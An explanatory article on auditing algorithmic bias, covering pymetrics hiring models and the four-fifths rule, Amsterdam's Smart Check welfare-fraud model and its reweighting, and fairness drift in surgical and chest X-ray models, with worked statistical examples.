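The auditors examined this process in the summer of 2020. They tried to get a biased model past the checks by supplying manipulated employee data, and failed. They also confirmed that the models did not use race, gender or obvious proxies such as postcodes as inputs. Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors' university, and four of its employees are among the paper's authors, though those four did not write or alter the results. The audit covered only the standard process before release. In one of the client projects the auditors received, the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias tests.

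### The four-fifths rule applied to one job

An impact ratio below 0.8 can easily arise by chance when few people apply. Bommasani and colleagues therefore counted a position as showing adverse impact only if it met two conditions:

impact ratio = s₁ ÷ s₂ < 0.8

z = (s₂ − s₁) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)] ≥ 1.96

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the group in question, s₂ is the selection rate of the group with the highest rate, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The z value is the gap between the two selection rates divided by the typical size of a gap produced by chance. If the two groups had equal underlying rates, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 by chance about 5% of the time.

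Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs, and 100 people from each of two groups apply for each job.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

In job 1, p is 0.5, so the typical gap from chance alone is √(0.25 × 0.02), or about 7 percentage points. The actual gap is 20 points, which gives a z of 2.8. Job 1 meets both conditions and shows adverse impact against group B, while job 2 shows it against group A. The combined figures show perfect equality, even though applicants from group B were at a disadvantage for job 1.

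With only 20 applicants per group and selections of 12 and 8, the impact ratio would still be 0.67, but z would fall to 1.3, so the position would not count as showing adverse impact.

Pooling jobs can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose the model for job 1 selects 80% of applicants from each group, and the model for job 2 selects 20% from each. If 80 people from group A apply for job 1 and 20 for job 2, while 20 people from group B apply for job 1 and 80 for job 2, the overall selection rates are 68% for group A and 32% for group B. The impact ratio is then 0.47, even though each model selects both groups at the same rate.

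### Totals that passed and positions that failed

Across all positions, pymetrics's models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. No racial group's ratio was below 0.8. The results were less balanced when the researchers tested each position separately, leaving out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

| | Recommended, all positions | Positions tested | Adverse impact, before correction | Adverse impact, after correction | Share of group's applications that went to such positions |
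|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Some of several hundred tests will cross the line by chance, so the researchers corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg method. It ranks the positions from lowest to highest p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups really had equal rates. It then keeps the first k positions, where k is the largest number for which the kth p-value is no higher than 0.05 × k ÷ the number of tests. On average, at most 5% of the positions kept should be false alarms. This expected share is the false discovery rate again, applied to jobs instead of people. The uncorrected figures also matter, because a regulator can investigate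 an employer over a single position.

The 82 positions were a tenth of those tested but received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, more than a quarter of the applications that group submitted. This may be partly because the z-test detects a gap more easily where many people apply. The gaps were also large, averaging about 29 percentage points. If the models had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have advanced.

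Gender gaps were much rarer. The researchers found adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one. But when they combined race and gender, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The 2020 audit had excluded such combinations by agreement with pymetrics, because the EEOC did not treat them as protected groups.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (2026), Bana, speaking to Smith, compared the pattern to a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. But only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, so few can have strongly favoured Black applicants over white ones. This suggests that dilution, in which jobs with little disparity mask larger disparities in others, mattered more. Suppose ten jobs of equal size each select 60%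 of group A, nine of them select 57% of group B, and the tenth selects 36%. The overall impact ratio is a comfortable 0.92, while the ratio in the tenth job is 0.60.

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published similar averages. For models built in 2019 and 2020 and used on about 400,000 candidates, they reported an average impact ratio of 0.93 between Black and white candidates, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios roughly followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have been below 0.8, so the published spread already suggested a problem with some individual models. In June 2023 the auditing firm BABL AI completed another review of pymetrics, *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023). The law's guidance appears to instruct auditors to merge data across positions and employers.

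Bommasani and colleagues call a purely pooled analysis an "improper, or at minimum an incomplete" reading of the federal guidelines, which were written for assessing an employer's hiring for particular jobs. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, told its members that the guidelines already require analysis by position. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment from Lichtenberg (2026) for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*. The data agreement also let the company start fixing problems before publication and have its efforts recorded in the paper, but the paper records none.

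The legal standard is itself being challenged. The EEOC plans to withdraw its hiring guidelines, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that they were unconstitutional, as Knappenberger (2026) reported for Courthouse News Service in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The office would presume that aptitude tests are related to the job. On that view, an employer with gaps as large as these could face little legal risk unless its test was irrational or arbitrary.

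### Why a model can pass before release and fail in use

The four-fifths test before release covered the bias group, not an employer's future applicants. Pymetrics drew the bias group from its worldwide database of past players, matched for language, type of device and sometimes region. People who apply for an analyst job at one bank may play the games differently from that sample (a case of distribution shift), and the differences between racial groups may be larger among these applicants.

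A model that only just passes can therefore easily fail on actual applicants. Suppose it recommends 60% of white players and 49% of Black players in the bias group, for an impact ratio of 0.82. If it then recommends 60% of white applicants but only 46% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.77. Searching through many combinations of features adds to the risk, because the search tends to pick a combination whose gap happens to be small in the bias group.

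But small slips like this cannot explain an average gap of 29 points. If a model recommends 60% of the most selected group, the rule allows a gap of at most 12 points. Either the applicants for some positions differed greatly from the bias group, or some models did not go through the standard checks as usual. Neither study shows which explanation is right.

As a second safeguard, Pymetrics said that it retested its models every year on actual applicants and replaced any that failed. Wilson and colleagues warned that the bias group might not resemble real job seekers and considered this retesting a reasonable remedy, but their audit did not cover it. The later study pooled each position's applications over the whole period, so it does not show whether retesting caught some of these gaps after the first year. It does show that tens of thousands of applications went through models with large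 gaps despite any retesting.

The choice of training examples may also have contributed. Bana told Smith that the employees whose play trained the models probably weren't a diverse group, though the researchers had no data on this. She also guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One balloon-popping game measures tolerance for risk, and someone living in poverty may well treat risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. She stresses that the study has no causal evidence for this. If she is right, removing names and résumés took away the obvious signals of race but left one in the behaviour the models were built to measure.

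### How far the evidence goes

About 60% of applicants have no recorded race, partly because employers could stop pymetrics from asking. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact as a result, since they left out many affected people and had to exclude many positions. That is plausible for the number of people affected, but the impact ratios could be too high or too low. If high-scoring Black applicants were less likely to state their race than low-scoring ones, for example, the measured gaps would be too wide.

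Estimates for small positions are also unreliable. The analysis included any position with at least 30 applicants whose race was recorded. If ten of those 30 were Black, a different result for one of them would change the Black selection rate by ten percentage points. The test also compares each group with the group that has the highest rate, which in a small position may be highest by chance. The correction for multiple tests does not address this. The results are therefore stronger evidence that many positions had large gaps than that any particular small position did.

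Many of the positions may not have been subject to US law. Only 16% of applicants listed the United States as their country, more than half listed no country, and the most common city was London. Bana criticised the vendor's earlier research for including overseas positions, and the same objection applies here. Where people applied for the same position from several countries, differences between countries could explain part of any gap between Asian and white applicants.

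The study also did not test whether the games predicted good work. Evidence of adverse impact can justify an investigation, but an employer may defend a test that measures what the job requires, unless a less discriminatory alternative would work as well. The researchers had no measure of applicants' quality and could not tell whether pymetrics could have built such an alternative. They also could not see which applicants the employers hired.

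Bana recommends that employers let a random subset of applicants through the first stage, whatever their scores, and see how they do. If people the model would have rejected work just as well, the employer has reason to drop or rebuild the model. She suggests doing this regularly, because a job may change while the model does not. Bommasani adds that vendors should measure adverse impact for each model separately, and that employers should ask for those results before buying.

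### The same vendor at many employers

Pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days. Someone who applied to two of its clients within that time did not play the games again for the second. If both clients used the same model, the applicant got the same score twice. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one company, though few people applied to two companies that shared a model.

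Different models could also reject the same person. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If rejections had been independent and each had occurred at the average rate of 41.8%, that share would have been about 3%. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, were recommended for none.

Some applicants would be rejected repeatedly even without a shared vendor, because weaker candidates tend to be rejected everywhere. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, repeated rejection was no more common than if each company had decided independently. But the economists had designed the applicants to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability, so the comparison cannot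 isolate the vendor's effect.

The researchers also had pymetrics run a random sample of past applicants through 495 models. Each of the 939 people with usable results was recommended by at least 52. But when the researchers limited each person to a plausible range of jobs, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. A vendor's error can therefore affect the same applicant at several employers, and no single employer's audit would reveal this.

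In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are trying to hold a maker of personnel software responsible for rejections at many employers. Derek Mobley filed the case in 2023, alleging bias by race, age and disability (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed a class action and asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people with age claims, arguing that it made none of the hiring decisions and that each customer configures the tools (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The hearing on breaking up the group is set for March 9, 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

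## Amsterdam's welfare model, corrected for one bias and found with the opposite one

Pymetrics tested its models on past players of its games, yet some of the models had large racial gaps among actual applicants. The city of Amsterdam had a similar experience with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. In the first test, the model wrongly flagged too many people with a migration background. The city corrected the bias, tried the model on live applications in 2023, and found that it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others.

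Outsiders can follow this case in unusual detail. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few public-sector systems in use have been independently evaluated. Amsterdam gave reporters its code and several versions of the model. As Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains, European privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals. The reporters had to trust the city's numbers. The city also could not exactly reproduce its own earlier results, although the new figures supported the same conclusions.

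### A model that adds up fifteen scores

Amsterdam's caseworkers read every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city adviser in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). An investigation can also delay money the applicant badly needs. The city wanted its Smart Check model to take over the caseworkers' first screening, flag fewer people and be right more often, without bias against vulnerable groups. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

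Amsterdam officials had good reason to worry about bias. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, income, housing situation, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and postcode, though they knew that the remaining features could act as proxies. They dropped age after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory panel of welfare recipients and their representatives.

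The city chose an explainable boosting machine. *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* (Meuwese, Parie and Voogt, 2024) explains that this type of model calculates a separate score for each feature and then adds the scores together, so staff can see how much each feature contributed. An application with a final score above 0.56 went to investigators. But the model calculates each feature's score with complex statistics, and Meuwese and colleagues doubt that the result would mean much to an applicant who wanted to contest a decision. Seeing that the number of addresses raised someone's score also doesn't reveal whether that feature is a proxy for migration.

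The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the case had been worth investigating. The labels covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate, so the training data included few ordinary, unsuspicious applicants. The city also admitted that the labelling left room for subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, the model would have learned to rate those applicants as more worth investigating.

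### The first test

In May 2022, the city's analysts ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts then re-examined the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants.

The city judged fairness by the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. The false positive rate has the same numerator but divides only by the people in the group who should not be flagged. The city chose the share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it thought focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

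On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which governments rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch nationals. Without this test, the city could not have known whether the model would increase or reduce bias. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the first version of the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers.

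### Reweighting the old cases

The developers responded by reweighting the training data. They gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had been worth investigating and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not. They gave less weight to Western applicants whose cases had not been worth investigating and to non-Western applicants whose cases had.

A standard formula for such weights, published by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders in 2012, takes the number of cases expected for each combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, and divides it by the actual number. The city's weights moved in the directions this formula gives. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 600 are Western and 400 non-Western, and 58% of all cases are labeled worth investigating. If nationality made no difference, 348 Western cases (58% of 600) would be labeled worth investigating. If only 300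 are, each of those gets a weight of 348 ÷ 300 = 1.16.

| Invented example | Actual cases | Cases if group and label were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 300 | 348 | 1.16 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 252 | 0.84 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 280 | 232 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 120 | 168 | 1.40 |

Before reweighting, 50% of the Western cases and 70% of the non-Western ones were worth investigating. After reweighting, the weighted share was 58% in both groups.

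This changes the model because training reduces the total error, and an error on a case with a weight of 1.40 now counts 1.4 times as much. Suppose that 80% of the non-Western applicants and 20% of the Western ones have had many addresses, and that within each group the number of addresses is unrelated to mistakes. In the raw data, 65% of people with many addresses were worth investigating, compared with 53% of the others, so the model learns to treat many addresses as suspicious. With the weights, the figure is 58% for both, so the feature no longer helps the model's predictions. Nationality is not an input to the model, but the developers need it to calculate the weights.

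The weights are calculated the same way whatever caused the original difference. They offset some of the unfairness if caseworkers had been unfair to non-Western applicants, but they remove a true pattern if those applicants really had made more mistakes, perhaps because the forms were harder for them.

On the test data, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share and closed the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city's internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. The bias against men, which the developers had not tried to correct, remained.

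In the *Researchworthiness* entry of its public Algorithm Register, the city said that Smart Check treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry lists the model as out of use, but the claim remained when the city last updated the page in September 2025.

### Why the fairness measures could not all agree

The city closed the gap on one measure, but the gap on another grew. The published figures for the original model help explain why. The last two rows of the table are derived from the rows above them.

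| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Base rate (derived) | 47% | 60% |
| True positive rate (derived) | 44% | 59% |

The model flagged 34.58 of every 100 Dutch applicants and was wrong about 39.60% of those, or 13.7 people. The false positive rate was 25.86%, so these 13.7 people were 25.86% of everyone who should not have been flagged, a group of 53. The other 47 were worth investigating, which makes the base rate 47%. The same calculation gives 60% for non-Dutch applicants.

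Two more quantities are needed to connect the measures. Precision is the share of flags that are right, or one minus the false discovery rate. The true positive rate is the share of people worth investigating whom the model flags. If p is the base rate, the model correctly flags p × true positive rate of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the people who should not be flagged, 1 − p, gives:

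false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × true positive rate

Suppose a model has a precision of two thirds and a true positive rate of 60% in both groups. Among 100 Dutch applicants, it correctly flags 28 of the 47 it should flag and wrongly flags half as many, 14 of the other 53, a false positive rate of 27%. Among 100 non-Dutch applicants, it correctly flags 36 of the 60 it should flag and wrongly flags 18 of the other 40, a rate of 45%. The false positive rates differ almost as much as those of the city's first model, even though precision and true positive rate are the same in both groups.

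Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in 2017, in a study of scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related result for risk scores in 2016. They showed that if a score means the same probability in two groups, the groups cannot also have both the same average score among people who turn out positive and the same average score among those who turn out negative. Both results have exceptions when the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

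The same arithmetic applies to the city's own measure. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by 1 − p. With base rates of 47% and 60%, a model with equal false positive shares would still have a false positive rate about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant with a faultless application could reasonably object, even though the model would meet the city's standard of fairness.

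These base rates are also only as reliable as the investigators' judgements. If investigators found fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants, the true difference between the groups is smaller than 13 points, and some flags counted as correct were wrong.

Lighthouse Reports goes further than the theorem and compares the problem to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. The proofs rule out equality on every measure at once. They do not prevent a developer from narrowing every gap. Suppose a better model, with the same base rates, found 80% of the cases worth investigating in both groups and had false positive rates of 10% for Dutch and 12% for non-Dutch applicants. Every gap would be smaller than in the city's first model:

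| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, in percentage points | City's first model | Hypothetical better model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 9.9 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| True positive rate | 15 | 0 |

The trade-off is much harder to avoid when the model gets no new information, as with reweighting. If the weights lower the scores of non-Dutch applicants, the model flags fewer of them, and those it still flags are the stronger cases. The false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants, already lower than for Dutch applicants, then falls further. This is probably why reweighting narrowed the gap in false positive rates but substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates.

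### A correction that made things worse for parents

Reweighting also affected people it was not aimed at. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the difference grew after the correction. The increase was not mathematically inevitable. One plausible cause is that the model came to rely less on features linked to migration and more on features that parents tend to share, but the published totals are not enough to confirm this.

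The city did not notice, because its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials about this kind of problem in a letter, arguing that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall and still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Each further division leaves fewer people in each group, which makes such biases harder to detect.

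### The pilot

The city then used the reweighted model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, though the city's own pages date the start to April. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. A flag could now lead to a real investigation, but the model did not reject anyone. One employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision.

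Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch nationals. Both gaps were the reverse of those in the first test. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at picking cases that deserved investigation.

According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, which is more favorable to the model, Smart Check seemed to perform better than the old method in the final evaluation and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on performance. The pilot's design made this harder to settle because the model had replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. The accounts conflict less on bias than they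 seem to, because a small trial can produce a visible gap without showing that it would last.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot. The city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The council agreed in April 2024 to end the project.

### Possible reasons for the reversal

The best explanation for the excess flags is that the training data didn't resemble ordinary applications. The model was trained mostly on cases worth investigating, but caseworkers in Amsterdam normally flag only about 7% of applicants, so a threshold of 0.56 flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

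This mismatch does not explain why the bias changed direction. After reweighting, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had equal false positive shares on the test data, so the false positive rate was still about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. If those rates had stayed the same and the base rate had dropped to 7% in both groups, non-Dutch applicants would have been wrongly flagged about 30% more often, and the old bias would have returned.

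Overcorrection fits the result for nationality better. The developers set the weights to cancel a difference in the records of past investigations. If that difference was smaller among the people who applied in 2023, the same weights would have pushed the model too far against Dutch applicants. But overcorrection does not easily explain the result for gender. The developers had not corrected for gender, and the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often on the test data, so something else must have changed between the test and the pilot.

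The applicants may have changed, since the test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and the pilot took place more than a year later, mostly in summer. A model that is fair for one set of people is often unfair for another, as developers of medical models have also found. The investigators' standards may have changed too. They decide whether a flag was wrong, and they may have judged differently once their decisions had real consequences. The pilot's gaps disadvantaged women and Dutch nationals, as did those the city had found among its caseworkers. This could be because investigators more often cleared people in these groups, whoever had flagged them, or it could be a coincidence.

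Chance could plausibly explain the gender gap. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. The z value, calculated as for pymetrics's positions, is 1.4, well below the usual limit of 1.96. If the shares were 20% and 24.4%, z would be 2.1, just above the limit. The reporters' tests also compared eight demographic divisions, which makes at least one chance result more likely. Chance is a weaker explanation for the nationality gap, which Lighthouse Reports calls substantial.

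Running the original model on the pilot's applications would help separate these causes. If it also wrongly flagged more Dutch nationals, the applicants or the labels had changed. If it still wrongly flagged more non-Dutch people, the weights were the more likely cause.

### Was the attempt worthwhile?

Before the pilot began, the Participation Council had wanted the city to stop. In March 2022, its members advised that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. They put the share of fraudulent applications at only about 3% and thought processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. The city removed some features in response but went ahead. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, was not surprised by the result. She told the reporters that the council had always considered the caseworkers' process discriminatory as well.

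De Zwart also advised the city in November 2023 to end the whole project, because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it needed the model. He would have preferred an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. This objection concerns what the city should use predictions for, so better test results would not have answered it.

Meuwese and colleagues take a middle position. They credit Amsterdam with more care than Rotterdam, which had used a less explainable model with more than 60 features. But they note that Amsterdam never explained why it needed machine learning or why it had not considered simpler rules. Meuwese and both colleagues are connected with Algorithm Audit, a foundation whose expert committee accepted risk profiling in welfare under strict conditions. The committee recommended combining risk profiling with selection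 by staff and random samples. A random sample would have shown Amsterdam how often ordinary applications contained mistakes, including those from people nobody suspected.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but Groot Wassink thought it would be very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser, later ruled out using AI to evaluate applicants again. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on advice from the consultancy Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, spoke with a colleague about how the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person. She also objected that the council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to launch, after years of work.

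The pilot exposed problems that the earlier checks had missed, and the city sensibly stopped it after three months instead of explaining them away. But it is much less clear that stopping made the process fairer to applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that the city went back to caseworkers its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, told the reporters that nobody had systematically tried to correct that bias. The city promised a report on bias among its staff, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times, according to the Pulitzer Center story.

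## Medical models used on new patients, in new hospitals and in later years

Amsterdam's pilot was too small to show why the bias had changed direction. Medical researchers have much larger datasets. They can run one model on patients from several countries, or on patients treated over ten years in one health system, and see whether the gaps between groups stay the same.

A model can start missing a larger share of cases in one group than in another even when nobody changes it and it treats similar patients alike. Suppose a model finds 90% of severe cases of a disease and 50% of mild ones, whichever group the patient belongs to. At the first hospital, half of each group's cases are severe, so the model finds 70% of cases in both groups. At the second, 80% of group A's cases are severe but only 20% of group B's, perhaps because people in group A wait longer before seeing a doctor. There, the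 model finds 82% of group A's cases and 58% of group B's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% |
| Second hospital | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58% |

A tester at the second hospital who compared only mild cases would find no difference between the groups. The model would still miss 42% of the sick people in group B and 18% of those in group A. Lowering the threshold for group B would narrow that gap but create a new one at the first hospital. A model that was better at finding mild cases would help at both hospitals.

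### Ten years of surgical risk scores

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, use "fairness drift" to mean a change over time in how much a model's performance differs between groups. They looked for it in 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals between 2013 and 2023. Their models copied the structure of an American College of Surgeons risk calculator that surgeons use to discuss the dangers of an operation with patients.

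The researchers trained three models on 2013 operations to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. Each was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Race was not an input. They then ran the models on every operation from 2014 to 2023 and compared each quarter's results between Black and white patients and between women and men.

Their two most relevant measures here are accuracy and calibration. Accuracy is the share of patients the model puts on the correct side of a risk threshold, which was 8.8% for readmission. Calibration is how well predicted risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 5 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 5% should have the complication. The researchers summarised calibration as the average distance between predicted and observed risk.

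Accuracy can make a model look better for a group than it is. In the 2013 test data, the readmission model was 9.6 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, but the share of future readmissions it identified was 13.8 points lower for women. Complications were rarer among women, so the model put more women below the shared threshold. This was correct for most women but wrong for many who were later readmitted.

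Alongside the fixed models, the researchers ran copies that they updated when calibration got worse. A monitoring program compared predicted risks with recent outcomes and raised an alert if the errors grew. The researchers then used a statistical test to decide whether to leave the model alone, shift all its predicted risks up or down, or make more flexible corrections. The test favoured the smallest change that would help. Over the ten years, the mortality model received two corrections, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six. The monitoring program tracked only the patient population as a whole, and each correction applied to everyone.

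### What happened to the gaps

Accuracy and calibration got worse over time in all three fixed models. The gaps between groups followed no single pattern.

| Gap | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, race, accuracy | Stable | Stable |
| Pneumonia, race, accuracy | Widened | Widened |
| Readmission, sex, accuracy | Widened | Returned to near its original size |
| Mortality, sex, accuracy | Widened | Widened less |
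| Pneumonia, sex, accuracy | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Pneumonia, sex, calibration | Narrowed | Stable, and larger than in the fixed model in later years |

The readmission model had the largest overall decline, but its racial gap stayed stable because performance fell similarly for Black and white patients. A hospital that tracked only the gap would have missed the decline. Updating the model restored its overall accuracy and calibration without changing the racial gap in either, but the model then identified a smaller share of readmissions than it had at the start.

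The pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women, so the gap between them narrowed without either group benefiting. Over the same years, the accuracy gap between women and men widened, so whether the model had become fairer depended on the measure.

The pneumonia model also lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for white patients. It was 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients in 2013, so the faster decline must have erased that lead before a gap opened in the other direction. Updating the model improved accuracy for both groups but did not close that gap.

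Updating a model to fit the whole population can make it less accurate for a small group. Suppose a model correctly predicts an average pneumonia risk of 3% for both men and women, and better care then lowers the true rate to 2% among men only. If 91% of patients are men, as in the VA data, the overall rate is now about 2.1%. If an update lowers every prediction so that the overall average matches this rate, the average prediction will be nearly right for men but almost a third too low for women.

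The effect in the actual pneumonia model was milder. Updating improved calibration more for men than for women, which prevented the gap between them from narrowing as it otherwise would have. A hospital could still reasonably prefer the updated model, since narrowing the gap does little good if it comes from worse predictions for one group. Reporting each group's results alongside the gap would make this choice clear.

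Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, though they used a stricter p-value limit than usual (0.01). There were too few patients of other races to analyse, and the results were less certain for women than for men. They also didn't identify what caused each change. Some outcome rates were unusual in 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, and the share of operations performed on women rose from 7.6% to 11.5% over the period.

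### Chest X-ray models at other hospitals

The surgical models had received no bias correction, so their results cannot show whether a correction lasts. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this with corrected models at new hospitals. They trained 3,456 versions of an image model on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, the patient trait, the training method and the settings, and then ran them on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

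For diagnoses such as an enlarged heart, the study compared the share of patients with the condition that the model missed in each group. For the label "no finding", it compared how often the model cleared someone who was ill. Both errors can delay treatment. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts the model missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100.

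Several corrections could close such gaps on the Boston data with little loss of overall performance. One focused training on the group with the worst results. Another trained a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal representation of the image, and trained the first network to make those predictions fail.

A model's fairness in Boston did not reliably predict its fairness elsewhere. For 16 combinations of diagnosis and trait, the researchers calculated the correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap on the other X-rays. In five combinations it was negative, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. In three more it was positive but weak. For gaps by age in diagnosing fluid around the lungs, it was 0.98, so fairness sometimes transferred very well. Overall performance transferred well in every combination,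 so a hospital could confirm that an imported model works well overall and still not know whether it works equally well for different groups of patients.

A model whose error rates were nearly equal without any correction can also become unequal on new data. One trained on the California X-rays wrongly cleared women and men at rates only 0.1 points apart. On the Boston X-rays, that error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The two collections had very different shares of images labeled "no finding", with 40% in Boston and 10% in California.

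A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing the new hospital's data. Yang and colleagues found that gaps at new hospitals were smaller, on average, when they chose the model whose internal representation contained the least information about the patient's group than when they chose the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. The method with a second network that guesses the patient's group did best. One plausible reason is that a model that relies less on group membership is affected less when the link between group and disease changes. The edit that Karvonen and Marks used to hide race from hiring models is based on a similar idea.

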